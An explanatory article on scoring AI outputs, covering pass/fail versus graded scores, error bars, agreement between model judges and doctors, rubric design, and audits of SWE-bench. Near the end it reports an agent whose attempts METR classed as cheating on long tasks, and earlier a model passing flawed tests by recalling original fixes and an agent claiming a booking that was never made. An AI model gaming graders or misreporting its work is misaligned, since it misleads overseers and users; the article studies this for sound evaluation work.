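# Graded, Probabilistic and Human-Reviewed Evaluation of AI Outputs

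## What pass/fail grading is and what can replace it

To evaluate an AI model, people give it a set of tasks, score what it produces, and use the scores to decide, for example, which model to buy or whether to release a new version. Most evaluators mark each answer right or wrong and report the percentage right. This is usually enough for arithmetic. A legal summary or a letter to a patient is harder to mark this way, because it can be mostly right, or qualified readers can disagree about whether it is right. To deal with this, evaluators use scales with more than two values, stated probabilities, repeated runs, panels of experts, and, for some uses, a person who reads the output before anyone acts on it.

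### From task to decision

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Most of these studies used simulated or de-identified messages. Suppose a clinic wants a language model to draft such replies, and a patient who takes a blood thinner writes to ask whether he can use ibuprofen for a sore knee. He should not do so without a doctor's approval, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding.

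The task is the patient's message and the conditions for a successful reply. The output is the draft the model writes. A grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, scores the output. The clinic repeats this for, say, 100 messages, averages the scores, and compares the average with the standard it has set for adopting the tool.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, lays out much the same chain but adds the trial, which is a single attempt at a task. Distinguishing trials from tasks matters because a model can write a different reply each time it receives the same message. Anthropic also separates the record of what a system did from the state of the world afterwards. For example, a travel agent program can report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. An evaluator therefore has to choose what the grader will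 look at before choosing a scale.

### Binary grading

Binary grading uses a function $g$ that takes an output $r$ and returns one of two values:

$$g(r) \in \{0, 1\}$$

The average of $g$ over all the tasks is the share that passed, which evaluators call accuracy or the pass rate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) add to the definition the condition that "I don't know" always earns 0, and they argue that binary grading therefore rewards guessing. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading for their main result. Ten is a small sample, but it includes several of the tests that developers cite most. In three of the nine, a language model does at least some of the grading by judging whether an answer matches the reference, so a 0 or a 1 doesn't always come from a mechanical check.

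A mechanical check costs almost nothing to run. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in Python software, passes a fix if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no other test breaks. Anthropic describes such program-based graders as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, but says their main weakness is that they tend to reject good answers in an unexpected form. Pass rates are also easy to compare across models and years.

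A less obvious argument for binary grading is that it forces whoever writes the task to decide what success means. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. The final decision is also often yes or no, as when the clinic decides whether to send a reply. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a practitioner's guide, favours yes/no verdicts from model graders partly because they make it easy to calculate what share of the bad responses a grader catches.

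Many of these verdicts rest on a scale that nobody reports. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) models a pass or fail as a hidden score compared with one cutoff. As a rough guide, replacing pass/fail grading is worth the trouble when there is a hidden scale worth recovering. A multiple-choice test has none, because the answer is either C or it isn't. But a grader who passes the ibuprofen reply has decided that it is good enough, and the verdict alone doesn't show how close the call was.

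### The standard error of an average

Say 70 of the clinic's 100 drafts pass. A different 100 messages would have produced a somewhat different figure, and the standard error measures how large that variation typically is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. For scores of 0 and 1 with average $\bar{s}$ over $n$ tasks, the standard error is then

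$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

For the clinic, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100}$, or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, here from 61% to 79%, so a rival tool with a pass rate of 75% might be no better. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. In a fictional example from Miller, a model scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics questions, with a standard error of 0.7 points.

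Graded scores need the more general formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Miller notes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the 0/1 formula even for fractional scores, which tends to overstate the uncertainty. Understating it is probably more dangerous, and this can happen when several questions about the same text are treated as independent. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence. The clinic would have the same problem if it treated ten messages from one patient as independent.

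The meaning of an average score also depends on which questions it is meant to cover. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population carry more uncertainty, and two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on that population. Neither kind of uncertainty interval accounts for mistakes by the grader. If the grader approves unsafe replies, testing more messages makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

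### Four different sevens

The clinic could replace or supplement its pass/fail verdict with a graded score, a stated probability, a success rate or a distribution of ratings. People often confuse these measurements, partly because any of them could produce the same number, such as seven.

A graded score, such as "7 out of 10", describes the quality of one text. A doctor marks the draft with a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached: four points for advising against ibuprofen, two for naming a safer painkiller, one for plain language, two for listing the signs of bleeding that should send the patient to hospital, and one for a number to call. The draft lacks the last two items, so it gets seven, and anyone with the rubric can see why it lost three points. Evaluators disagree about how fine such scales should be. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that models agreed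 less with people on graded labels than on binary ones, while *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the closest agreement on a 0–5 scale, of the three tested.

"70% likely to be right" is a probability the model assigns to its own draft before anyone grades it. One reply can't confirm or refute that figure, because 70% is compatible with the advice being right or wrong. To check the model's calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities match results, the clinic would have to collect, say, 100 replies given the same figure and see whether about 70 were right.

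"Right in 7 runs of 10" is a success rate. The clinic submits the same message ten times, and seven of the drafts advise against ibuprofen while three tell the patient to take it. The rate measures how reliably the model handles this message, not how correct any single draft is. An average over many messages can hide this reliability. NIST gives an example from real tests. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid, but their results on any one question were more consistent for the table problems.

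"7 of 10 doctors approve" is a distribution of ratings. Of ten doctors who read one draft, seven would send it and three would not send it without the bleeding signs. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, treat every item as having such a distribution and point out that turning it into a yes or no requires a cutoff, which is a matter of policy. With the same ratings, the draft passes at a cutoff of 50% and fails at 80%.

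Only the rubric score drops the verdict of right or wrong. The other three methods count such verdicts across many replies with the same stated confidence, across repeated runs, or across doctors. The four methods can therefore give very different results for the same draft. For example, a draft might score 7 on the rubric while the model states 95% confidence in it and all ten runs give the correct advice on ibuprofen. Yet only two of ten doctors might approve it, because the other eight consider it disqualifying that the draft leaves out the signs of bleeding.

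The remedies differ as well. A draft that scores 7 on the rubric needs another paragraph. Editing the draft won't fix a success rate of 7 in 10, because the next patient who asks may get one of the three bad answers. If the doctors are split, the clinic should find out why. The cause may be a professional disagreement that a better model would not remove.

### Model judges and kappa

Having ten doctors each read 100 drafts takes 1,000 readings. A cheaper option is a model judge, a language model that receives another model's output, usually with a rubric and instructions, and returns a score. Anthropic says model judges can grade free-form text that programs can't, but warns that they cost more than programs, can give different scores at different times, and need calibration against people.

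Governments' testing bodies give similar advice. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It recommends automated grading for its scale and consistency, but warns that automation encourages evaluators to focus on whatever a machine can score easily. It also recommends checking the automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. In the usual check, as Guerdan and colleagues describe it, several people rate each output. The evaluators combine those ratings into one "gold label" that they treat as correct, then count how often the automated judge matches it.

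The raw percentage of matches can mislead. Suppose a doctor and a model judge each read the same 100 drafts:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves | 70 | 10 |
| Doctor rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 drafts, which looks good. But a judge that approved every draft without reading it would also agree with this doctor 80 times. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

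$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The doctor and the judge each approve 80% of the drafts. If their verdicts were independent, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. For the judge that approves everything, chance agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.

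Kappa runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* describes values from 0.21 to 0.40 as fair and from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate. The agreement in the table is fair on this scale, yet the judge approved half of the 20 drafts that the doctor rejected.

Experts often agree only moderately among themselves, so a kappa near 1 may be too strict a standard for a model judge. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, required its judge to agree with the majority of the experts at least as well as the experts agreed with one another on average, and to detect failures well enough. The judge reached a kappa of 0.54, compared with 0.43 among the experts. This standard is sensible but slightly generous, because a majority vote smooths out individual errors and is easier to match than a single expert. The sample was small,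 at 190 verdicts on items graded by four planners.

### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

People use "human review" to mean two different things. In a test, a person scores outputs to measure how good the system is. Nobody acts on those outputs, so a careless reviewer distorts only the measurement. In a workflow, a person checks an output before it takes effect and can correct or block it, so a careless reviewer lets a mistake reach the people it affects, such as patients.

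*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers a simulated study by Tailor and colleagues, in which eye specialists judged between 54% and 90% of a model's answers appropriate as replies to patients, depending on the subspecialty. It also covers a study of live use by Tai-Seale and colleagues, who examined 10,679 replies and found that physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, saved no time on replying and sent longer replies. The specialists' ratings measure only the drafts, so they don't show whether a busy physician would catch the 10% to 46% not judged appropriate.

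Checking before use can work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But clinicians know what they dictated, which probably makes errors easier to spot than in a reply a model wrote. The same review warns that omissions are especially hard to catch, since the reader has to notice something that isn't there. The missing bleeding signs in the ibuprofen reply are such an omission.

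How much checking an output deserves depends on the stakes. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from the director of the US Office of Personnel Management, quotes the definition that federal agencies must follow. Under it, a use of AI is "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, among other things, someone's civil rights, access to a job or credit, or health and safety. The stakes therefore depend on how an output is used. The ibuprofen reply carries few risks as a test item but serious ones when it is sent to a patient.

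Kupor adds that a formal sign-off changes nothing if officials simply ratify what the AI produced. But if an official independently reviews the underlying record, the use generally falls outside the high-impact category. This rule may work for administrators, but it is awkward for evaluators because it lowers a use's rating because of a review whose quality may itself be in doubt. A more cautious evaluator would assume the reviewer had missed the AI's mistake and rate the stakes by how serious the harm would be, how many people it would reach and whether anyone could undo it.

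## What is lost when an output is only passed or failed

A clinic that passes 70 of 100 drafted replies learns how many were good enough, but not how good they were. If another tool writes slightly better drafts, most verdicts stay the same, because a very bad draft that improves a little still fails, and a good draft would have passed anyway. Only drafts just below the pass mark switch from fail to pass. The clinic therefore needs more drafts to detect the improvement than it would if it scored each draft's quality, and under some simple assumptions it can calculate how many more.

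### How much a cut costs

Suppose the quality of a tool's drafts follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and a grader can score it without error. Quality is measured in standard deviations. The pass mark is at $z$ on this scale, and a share $p$ of the drafts lies above it.

Now let the rival be better by a small amount $\delta$. If the clinic compares average scores, it is looking for a difference of $\delta$, and each score has a variance of 1. If it compares pass rates, the difference is only about $\varphi(z)\delta$, where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at the pass mark. That height determines how many drafts are close enough to cross. Each verdict has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The information in a measurement is the squared difference divided by the variance, so the verdicts keep this share of the information in the scores:

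$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

With the pass mark at the average, $\varphi(z)$ is 0.399 and the share is 0.399² / 0.25, or 64%. Dividing 100 by the share gives the number of verdicts that are worth as much as 100 scores:

| Share of drafts that pass | Information kept | Verdicts needed to match 100 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 70% | 58% | 174 |
| 90% | 34% | 292 |
| 99% | 7% | 1,394 |

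The figures for 10% and 1% are the same as those for 90% and 99%. Very easy and very hard tests therefore lose the most information, because few outputs lie near the cut. *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging*, a psychology paper, gives the square root of the same expression for tests that score a continuous ability as success or failure. It likewise warns that the loss depends on how hard the test is.

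*Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that no yes/no rule can keep more than 64% (exactly 2/π) of the information in a normally distributed measurement. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) tell medical researchers that splitting a variable at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data, but that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. On the assumptions above, five equal-sized groups keep about 90% of the information, so the clinic would gain little from a 100-point scale.

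Researchers don't seem to make up for the lost information in practice. Erik van Zwet (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes a study he wrote with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised medical trials. Two thirds of the trials had a binary outcome. These trials had more patients on average than those with a numerical outcome, yet their standard errors were larger and fewer of their results were statistically significant. Some binary outcomes are unavoidable, such as whether a patient died, but in many cases the researchers had measured something on a scale and then reduced it to two categories.

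The assumption that scores contain no noise matters a good deal when people do the scoring, because two doctors rarely give the same draft the same mark. If the variance of the noise in their scores were 57% of the variance in true quality, error-free pass/fail verdicts with the cut at the median would be just as informative as the scores. An automated test that never errs could therefore be more informative than a panel of inconsistent doctors. Switching the same doctor to pass/fail wouldn't remove the noise, though, because a doctor who wavers between six and seven will often waver over the verdict too. The normal distribution is also an assumption. If nearly all drafts are either excellent or useless, a cut between the two groups loses very little information.

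Readers of van Zwet's post raised a better objection, which is that a pass mark can reveal differences that a comparison of averages misses. Suppose two tools write drafts of the same average quality, but the quality of the second tool's drafts varies twice as much. A pass mark half a standard deviation (of the first tool) below the average fails 31% of the first tool's drafts and 40% of the second's. A clinic would certainly want to know this. Van Zwet agreed that a pass mark can pick up such differences and said that whether this is good or bad depends on the context. The sensible response is to record the scores and apply the pass mark afterwards, since nobody can recover the scores from the verdicts. Another reader pointed out that a track coach makes a yes-or-no decision about who goes to the Olympics but still times runners in seconds.

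### Apparent jumps in ability

All-or-nothing scoring can also distort trends across model sizes. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities emergent if they were absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones. If abilities really appear this way, nobody can forecast them by watching small models improve.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in ability reported as models grow came from the choice of metric. Suppose a model is adding numbers whose sum has ten digits, and it gets each digit right independently with probability $q$. It gets the whole answer right with probability $q^{10}$. If $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore looks like a sudden jump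 when only fully correct answers count. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many edits separated them from the right answer, the improvement was smooth. They also found that smaller models scored above zero on the original metric when the test had enough questions to detect their occasional correct answers.

The paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but it didn't settle the matter. Wei objected that for many tasks people want the exact answer, and a sum that is off by one is wrong. In 2024 Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models stay near chance, even with continuous metrics, until their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, falls below a threshold. So the choice of metric probably explains some of the jumps but not others. Wei's objection is fair for someone deciding whether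 to rely on a model today, but a forecaster can't tell from a row of zeros whether a model is getting close.

### Code that passes its tests

A pass-or-fail result can also be a precise measure of the wrong thing. On SWE-bench Verified, a bug fix only has to pass the project's tests. Real software projects have a stricter standard, because a maintainer (a developer responsible for the project) reads the proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the official code.

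In March 2026 METR, a non-profit research group that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects and had them review 296 changes written by five AI models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change, though it concedes that they may sometimes have guessed from the style. The maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the automated grader, and METR counted those that had failed as rejected. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

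Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average about 24 percentage points below the automated pass rates, compared with about 35 points without it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

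The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some passed the tests but didn't fix the bug. These reasons showed progress that was not visible in the yes/no verdicts. The share of accepted changes barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many of the newer model's failures were only a matter of code quality, where the older model had failed the tests outright. GPT-5 was markedly weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. That is useful to know when choosing a model, and the weakness is easy to fix if better instructions help.

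The 68% shows that human verdicts near the pass mark are noisy too. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, and the average rating was about 90%. So they rejected at least a sixth of the changes despite rating them that highly. A pass/fail record gives a change that needs one more comment the same zero as a change that does nothing. METR repeated its analysis with "more than 80% of the way there" as the pass mark and again found that scores fell by roughly half, so the maintainers' strictness about final details doesn't explain the gap.

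METR's margin of error is probably too small, however. METR gives the 24-point gap a standard error of 2.7 points but treats the 68% baseline as exact. That baseline comes from only 47 changes and has a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. Based on METR's adjusted and unadjusted gaps, the adjusted gap would still be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%.

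METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code, since better prompting might fix many of the problems. The models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use. METR also found that merge rates rose more slowly than automated pass rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but calls this weak evidence because the result depends on which models it includes. It still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports co-author Joel Becker's view that AI is improving fast enough to close even a tenfold gap before long.

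An earlier, smaller study found a similar result. In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the tests in 38% of its runs (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none ready to merge, though four had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't properly do what the task required.

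Those four changes would have counted as successes under the tests and failures under the review. The most informative figure is the time a person would need to repair the work. METR put this at 26 minutes on average for changes that passed the tests, compared with the 1.3 hours the tasks had taken the original developers. These are rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects, and four changes are very few. Still, a manager deciding whether to use the model would learn more from an estimate that it saves about two thirds of the work than from either verdict.

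### Good code that fails its tests

Automated graders also sometimes fail correct outputs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the problems audited.

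In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they demanded a particular implementation. One problem was to make a code-analysis tool read type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function expects. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one change to a mathematics library had fixed three bugs, but the problem description covered only one of them and the tests checked for all three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

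A model can still pass such a test if it remembers the original fix from its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter name that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included both that name and the software version that had introduced it. In a binary record, this looks the same as any other success. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts.

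OpenAI's 59.4% doesn't necessarily contradict the METR study, where maintainers reviewed some changes that the automated grader had failed and found only 1 issue in 27 where it had rejected valid work. OpenAI audited the problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have broken tests. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, would be flawed. This is a minimum, because some of the 362 may also be flawed. METR's 27 issues came from a pilot and a later check, not a random draw, and even in a random sample, 1 in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

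The two figures also measure different things. OpenAI's engineers assessed whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether it had rejected a change they would have merged. An unfair test that rejects a bad change doesn't reject any good work, and many changes are bad by these maintainers' standards. They turned down nearly a third even of the human-written ones. A benchmark can therefore have many flawed tests but few wrongly rejected changes. If METR did underestimate how much good work the grader rejects, the true gap between the automated pass rates and the maintainers' verdicts is somewhat narrower than 24 points, because METR counted the good changes that the grader rejected as unmergeable.

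The audit also conflicts with an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, which was confident that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed, partly because they come from changes that maintainers had merged. A merge suggests that the original fix was sound, but it is weak evidence that the tests accept other fixes, so OpenAI's figure seems more credible.

After its first audit, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a check of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter first flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all the tasks), and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). In 9.4% of the tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was tests that check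 too little, which favours the models by letting incomplete fixes pass.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the whole set. That minimum rises to 14.4% on the engineers' count. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, which is a reason to want independent audits, but the arithmetic is enough to show that the top scores had become hard to interpret. Wrong passes and wrong failures can also cancel out in the average, so a pass rate may be close to the truth while many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Anyone who uses those verdicts to find a model's weaknesses will then be misled.

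### Attempts that are neither a pass nor a fail

Some attempts don't fit either category. METR tests how long a task AI agents can handle and summarises the result as a 50% time horizon. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this is the time a person would need for tasks that an agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can keep running. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of success against task length and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

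In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and classed some of its attempts as cheating. A binary score has no place for these. METR's usual rule is to mark them as failures, on the view that the agent didn't do the task as intended. One could also mark them as successes because the agent met the grader's condition, or leave them out. METR tried all three:

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
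|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the agent's behaviour is the same in every row. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measure of what the model can do.

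The right rule depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that plans to give the model long assignments should count cheating as failure, because it would have to redo the work. Someone worried about how capable the model might be can't assume that it would have failed the same tasks had it tried them honestly. A third category in the results, with a count of cheating attempts at each task length, would serve both readers better than any single horizon.

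## Rating scales and rubrics

A clinic that wants more than a pass or a fail from its graders could ask a doctor for one mark out of five, or for forty separate verdicts that a formula combines into a score. More structure makes a score easier to explain, but someone has to write all the criteria, and splitting a judgement into pieces can make a model judge less accurate.

### From one mark to a tree of criteria

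The simplest design is one overall rating. A doctor reads the draft reply and gives it 4 out of 5, for example. Rating the draft takes little longer than reading it, and the doctor can consider things nobody thought to list. But the clinic doesn't learn why the draft lost a point, and two doctors may mean different things by a 4.

Describing each level fixes part of this. The clinic might define 5 as "ready to send", 4 as "needs better wording", 3 as "leaves out something the patient should know", 2 as "contains a factual error" and 1 as "could harm the patient". Some drafts will fit two levels, such as one that is clumsily worded and lacks a warning. The graders then need a rule, such as assigning the lowest level that applies.

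A list of weighted criteria splits the judgement up. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, wrote such lists to test AI systems that search the web and produce long reports. They have 101 research requests, each with 20 to 43 criteria, and each criterion has a weight between −5 and +5. Positive weights reward things a good report contains, and negative weights penalise errors. A model judge marks each criterion as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available:

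$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $m_i$ is its mark. For example, a rubric might have three positive criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and one error worth −4. A report that satisfies the first criterion, half satisfies the second and misses the third earns 6.5 of 10 points, or 65%. If it also makes the error, its score drops to 25%.

A rubric with hundreds of items is easier to weight as a tree than as a flat list, because its writer only has to compare items on the same branch. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses trees to grade AI agents that try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The top of each tree is a broad goal, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. The rubric's writers split this goal into smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes.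 These final requirements, the leaves, get a yes or a no. Each leaf covers whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's.

Suppose a paper has a main experiment with a weight of 3 and a follow-up with a weight of 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| Branch | Leaf | Weight within branch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Code is correct | 1 | 1 |
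| Main experiment | Code ran | 1 | 1 |
| Main experiment | Results match | 2 | 0 |
| Follow-up | Code is correct | 1 | 1 |
| Follow-up | Results match | 1 | 1 |

Each branch gets the weighted average of its leaves. The main experiment scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 50%, and the follow-up scores 2 / 2 = 100%. The top of the tree gets the weighted average of the branches, (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 4 = 62.5%. The failed leaf made up half of a branch that counts for three quarters of the total, so the agent lost 37.5%. Multiplying weights in this way turns any tree into a weighted list, so a tree changes how people choose the weights but produces the same kind of score.

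The agent in this example gets half marks for an experiment whose results it failed to reproduce. Starace and colleagues intended this, because they wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improve. But the best average score in their tests, 21.0%, therefore doesn't show that the agent replicated 21% of the findings. Rubrics this detailed also take a long time to write and apply. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, and each rubric took several weeks to write with help from one of the replicated paper's authors. Grading one attempt can take an expert tens of hours, so they used a model judge for most of the grading. Their best judge reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human verdicts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the judge's passes that were right with the share of true passes it found.

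Side-by-side ranking drops scores altogether. A grader sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one, as experts do in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Nobody has to agree on what a 4 means. Evaluators can still turn the results into a scale, for instance with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each tool a strength $s$ and predicts that A beats B with probability

$$\frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

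If A beats B three times in four and B beats C three times in four, the strengths are 9, 3 and 1, and A should beat C nine times in ten. These strengths are only relative, so one tool comes first even if all three give dangerous advice. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) add that side-by-side grading is of little use when there is no second output to compare, as would be the case for a clinic with only one tool.

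### When good points pay for a dangerous one

Any scoring method that adds up points lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose a patient asks what to take for a headache, and the rubric has nine criteria worth one point each and a two-point penalty for a dangerous dose. Reply A meets seven criteria and scores 7/9. Reply B meets all nine but recommends three times the safe daily amount of paracetamol, so it scores (9 − 2)/9. Both get 78%, even though reply A is only missing a couple of sentences and reply B could cause liver failure.

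A larger penalty helps, but it counts for less in a long rubric. The heaviest penalty in Sharma and colleagues' scheme is 5 points. A rubric with 25 positive criteria averaging 3 points each has 75 points available, so even an error that makes a report actively harmful would lower its score by less than 7 percentage points. They class criteria weighted 4 or 5 as mandatory and the rest as optional, and they warn that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a sound report that lacks polish. The score doesn't distinguish these cases because it adds mandatory and optional points together.

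A veto criterion sets the whole score to zero if the reply contains a certain error. Reply B then gets 0 and reply A keeps its 78%. But one mistaken verdict can also give a good reply a zero. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies contain a dangerous dose, and a model judge catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the other 980. It vetoes 67 replies, 49 of which had no dangerous dose. Each additional veto criterion can add more false alarms, so it makes sense to keep vetoes for a few errors that graders can identify reliably, and to have a person confirm each veto. The five-level scale above includes a veto, since a draft that could harm the patient gets a 1 however well it reads.

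Minimum rules are less drastic, requiring a reply to reach a certain score on each part of the rubric, for instance on safety as well as overall. But each part has only a few criteria, so a single grading error matters more. If a grader judges each of four safety criteria correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, a reply that meets all four gets full marks only 81% of the time. Accepting three out of four would pass such a reply 99% of the time, but a reply could then miss a safety criterion and still pass.

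The clinic could also leave the average unchanged and report severe errors alongside it, for example an average of 78% with dangerous advice in 2 out of 100 replies. This is probably the best default because the reader sees both facts. But it doesn't give a single number for ranking tools, so someone has to decide how much extra quality would justify a slightly higher risk of serious harm. Measuring rare errors also takes large samples. A tool that makes no severe errors in 100 replies could still have a true severe error rate of about 3%.

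### The case for yes/no labels

Some practitioners think most of these scales are a mistake. The machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain argues in *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (hamel.dev, 2025) that the difference between neighbouring points such as 3 and 4 is subjective, that raters choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and that scales need larger samples to detect a difference. He would track gradual progress with several yes/no checks, such as whether a reply includes each of five expected facts.

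A study by Sharma and colleagues seems to support him. It compared model judges' verdicts with those of nine human experts on 303 reports, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. Macro F1 rose from between 0.53 and 0.57 with the three categories to between 0.72 and 0.76 with only two.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because using fewer categories can raise agreement figures even if the grading is no better. A judge that assigned verdicts at random in the right proportions would have a macro F1 of about 0.33 with three categories and 0.50 with two. Rescaling Sharma's results so that random verdicts score 0 and perfect ones score 1 gives about 0.32 for three categories and 0.46 for two, which reduces the advantage from about 19 points to 14.

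Sharma and her co-authors took three-category verdicts and merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied", which removed every disagreement between those two categories. The remaining increase in agreement therefore doesn't show that graders agree more when asked a yes/no question. It does suggest that "partially satisfied" is hard to apply consistently, which is a point in Husain's favour. The research tools ranked the same with or without partial credit. Gemini's scored 67.7% with it and 61.5% without it, OpenAI's 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's 56.6% and 48.7%.

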